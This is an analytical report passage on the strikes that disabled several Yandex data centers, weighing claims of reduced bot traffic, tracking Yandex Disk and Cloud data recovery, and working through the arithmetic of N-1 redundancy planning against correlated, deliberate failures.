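Meduza also reported that cybersecurity experts claimed Russian bot traffic fell to 49 percent of its usual level after the strikes. Bots are automated accounts and programs, some of which spread propaganda. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was less hatred and provocation on social media because there were fewer bots.

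The claim is plausible, because anyone who ran bots on Yandex's machines would have lost them along with everything else. But it rests on a post on X, and there are several reasons to doubt that it shows a fall in propaganda:

- "Bot traffic" often includes harmless programs, such as the crawlers that search engines use to read websites. Yandex runs a search engine. If crawlers produced half of the traffic and all of them stopped, the total would fall by half even if every propaganda account kept posting.
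- The result depends on how the experts recognize a bot and which days they compared. The strikes also kept ordinary users offline, which can change what automated detection picks up.
- Zelensky leads the country that carried out the strikes and benefits if people think they reduced propaganda.
- Operators can rent machines elsewhere, so a fall in the first few days would say little about the following month.

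The size of the drop is also uncertain. Meduza describes it as "almost half", but a fall to 49 percent is a drop of slightly more than half. Someone may have confused a fall *to* 49 percent with a fall *of* 49 percent. Until someone publishes the data, analysts should leave this effect out of any estimate of what the strikes achieved.

### Recovery up to December

By 14 October, Yandex had moved its critical services to backup sites but had not restored the damaged equipment, according to Antipov (2026) in *Минцифры готовит резервный аэродром для серверов. Яндекс спасают всей отраслью*. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that the company had prepared these sites in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more. Shadaev had reason to make the response look orderly, but his account fits the later figures.

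| Date | Files accessible on Yandex Disk | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | About 96% | |
| 29 October | | Company withdraws its financial guidance for 2026 |
| 10 November | | Yandex Cloud has recovered 97.16% of customer data and cannot recover the rest |
| 19 November | 99.55% | Disk's main functions work again |
| 2 December | 99.99% | |

The figures for Disk, Yandex's file storage service for the public, come from Infox.ru's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 96% данных на "Диске"* (2026), Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) and Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). All three rely on Yandex for these figures, which are averages. In late October, some users could open all their files while others were still missing some, so 96 percent restored did not mean that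 each user was missing 4 percent.

Business customers fared worse. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes Yandex as saying that the 2.84 percent of customer data it could not restore was on badly damaged equipment and that the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Some may have kept copies elsewhere, so the actual loss may be smaller. Customers who used Yandex's own backup tools lost nothing, according to Открытые системы's *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных* (2026). Business customers most likely fared worse because Yandex decided how many copies of Disk files to keep, while cloud customers had to turn on backups themselves. Yandex has since turned them on by default for new virtual machines.

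The strikes also had a financial cost that the data figures do not include. Yandex made all its cloud services free until the end of October, ServerNews reported. When it withdrew its guidance, it said that "additional external factors" made the rest of the year hard to assess. The share price fell only slightly that afternoon, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). The withdrawal shows that managers were uncertain, not that they expected a huge loss, and investors had already had almost three weeks to react.

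Restoring the data centers will take longer than restoring access to the data. In October, Радио Свобода's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* reported that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, or until April 2027. An analyst who dated the end of the outage to when files became accessible would miss the months in which Yandex has less spare capacity than before.

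### Practicing for the loss of one site

Meduza, citing BBC News Russian, reports that Yandex regularly held drills in which it shut down one of its six data centers and moved the work to the others. This is N-1 planning, and it is more than many companies do.

Meduza also argues that Yandex did not design its data centers with drones in mind, and cites a change to the company's user agreement on 11 October. The agreement now treats drone and missile attacks as force majeure, an event for which a company is not liable. This change is weak evidence about the design, because lawyers can add a clause about a danger that engineers had considered for years. The drills are better evidence of what the company was prepared for.

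The following example shows how N-1 planning can fail. The figures are invented, since Yandex's sites differ in size and it does not publish their loads. Suppose that a company has six equal data centers, each running at 80 percent of capacity. The total load is

6 × 0.8 = 4.8 sites' worth of work.

If one site fails, the other five can carry it at 96 percent of capacity. If three fail, the remaining three can carry only 3 of the 4.8, and the share without a machine to run on is

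(4.8 − 3) ÷ 4.8 = 37.5 percent.

If half of the third site keeps working, as part of Kaluga did, the share is 27 percent.

The drill would have correctly shown that the other sites had room for the work. It would not have shown whether customers' data would survive a fire, because in a drill the equipment stays intact and engineers can copy the latest data before switching a site off. They also choose the day and can stop if something goes wrong.

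### One in 50,000 or one in 100

A planner might have defended the six-site design with a calculation. Suppose that each site has a 1 percent chance of failing in any given week, and that the failures are independent. There are 20 ways to choose three sites out of six, so the chance that exactly three fail is

20 × 0.01³ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0000194.

Adding the chances of four, five or six failures brings the total to about 0.0000196, or roughly 1 in 50,000. At that rate, the company would lose three or more sites in the same week about once in a thousand years.

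If there is also a 1 percent chance each week that an adversary begins a campaign that disables three sites, the chance of losing at least three rises 500-fold, to about 1 in 100. The arithmetic for the independent failures was correct but, like the earlier calculation for three backup systems, it left out a common cause.

A weekly chance of 1 percent is high, equal to about 41 percent over a year. That may be reasonable for a country at war but far too high for one at peace. But even if the chance of a campaign is only 1 in 5,000 a week, or about 1 percent a year, a campaign is still ten times as likely as the coincidence. The planner would improve the estimate more by spending an afternoon on the chance of a campaign than by measuring each building's failure rate to another decimal place.

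An operator can keep making the same mistake after the first strike. If failures are treated as independent, then once one site has failed, the chance that at least two of the other five fail in the same week is about 1 in 1,000. An operator whose site has just been hit by an enemy drone should assume the chance is much higher.

### What an exercise could have found

Planners could have questioned the assumption without predicting the date or the targets. The Gulf strikes had shown seven months earlier that an adversary could disable several of one provider's sites, and the attacks on Kyiv showed that the danger existed in this war too. In the 15 days between the strikes of 23 September and the first strike on Sasovo, Yandex could have held an exercise simulating the loss of three sites, though it could not have built another data center.

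Shutting down three real sites would have caused the outage that the company wanted to avoid, so the exercise would have had to take place on paper or on a small copy of the system. Several of the problems that appeared in October were visible from information Yandex already had:

- **Missing backups.** A list of customers with data at one site and no second copy would have identified much of what Yandex later could not recover.
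- **Work that could wait.** If 40 percent of the load in the example can wait, the other 60 percent fits on three sites at 96 percent of capacity. Someone has to decide in advance whether payments come before video, and which customers count as urgent.
- **Shared sites.** Two of the three supercomputers were in the same place.
- **Users abroad.** Engineers could have tested whether someone in Almaty can still order a taxi when the Russian login system is down.

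These measures need little spare capacity, though they do cost money. Backups also protect against faulty disks and accidental deletion by employees, which might justify the expense even without an estimate of how likely a drone strike is.

Carrying the full load after losing three sites is more expensive. With six sites, each would have to be 60 percent larger for the remaining three to carry it. Adding sites of the original size is cheaper, as the next table shows for a constant total load of 4.8.

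| Sites lost | Work left unserved with six sites | With eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 58% | 17% |

Two more sites, or a third more capacity, are enough to survive the loss of three. If each site costs $500 million, the protection costs $1 billion, plus staff and electricity. That is probably too much for a company that expects such a campaign once in a hundred years, but it may be well worth the money for a company in a country at war.

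### For and against N-1 planning

In the example with independent failures, at least one site fails in about 6 percent of weeks, and in 97.5 percent of those weeks only one does. N-1 planning therefore covers nearly all ordinary failures, including fires, power cuts and botched repairs, while leaving at most a sixth of the capacity idle. Covering the loss of three of the six sites would leave half of it idle. N-1 planning is also easy to test, because a company can switch off one site. If nobody can rehearse a plan for losing three sites, its flaws may go unnoticed.

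The case against it is that the figure of one comes from experience with accidents, whereas an attacker can hit a second site because the first strike worked. That may take only a few more drones, while the defender needs another building. Eight sites would still have enough capacity after three strikes, but not after four. Adding sites within reach of the same drones also gives the attacker more targets.

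N-1 planning can also be misleading after the first loss. With five sites running at 96 percent, the company in the example has almost no spare capacity, and losing a second site would leave 17 percent of its work unserved. Power grid operators adjust the system after a failure so that it can survive the next one. A cloud company could do the same by pausing the least important 17 percent of its work as soon as the first drone hits. Some customers would wait unnecessarily if no second strike came, but if one did, the company would have chosen which services to stop rather than losing whichever ones ran at the site that was hit.

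Yandex had one day between the first and second strikes and two days between the second and third. That was probably enough time to pause a training run or a batch of video processing, but not to move a large customer's data.

Yandex is now spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Using more, smaller sites can help a cloud survive the loss of several without adding idle machines. Fifteen equally sized sites running at 80 percent of capacity can lose any three and still carry the full load, whereas six can lose only one. But fifteen sites need more guards, technicians and network lines than six, and an attacker may respond by sending more drones.

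AI training is harder to split between sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast connections. Yandex is keeping each of its three supercomputers whole and putting them in different places, as Российская газета's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) reports. One strike is then less likely to stop all three, but it can still stop any one of them and the training running on it.
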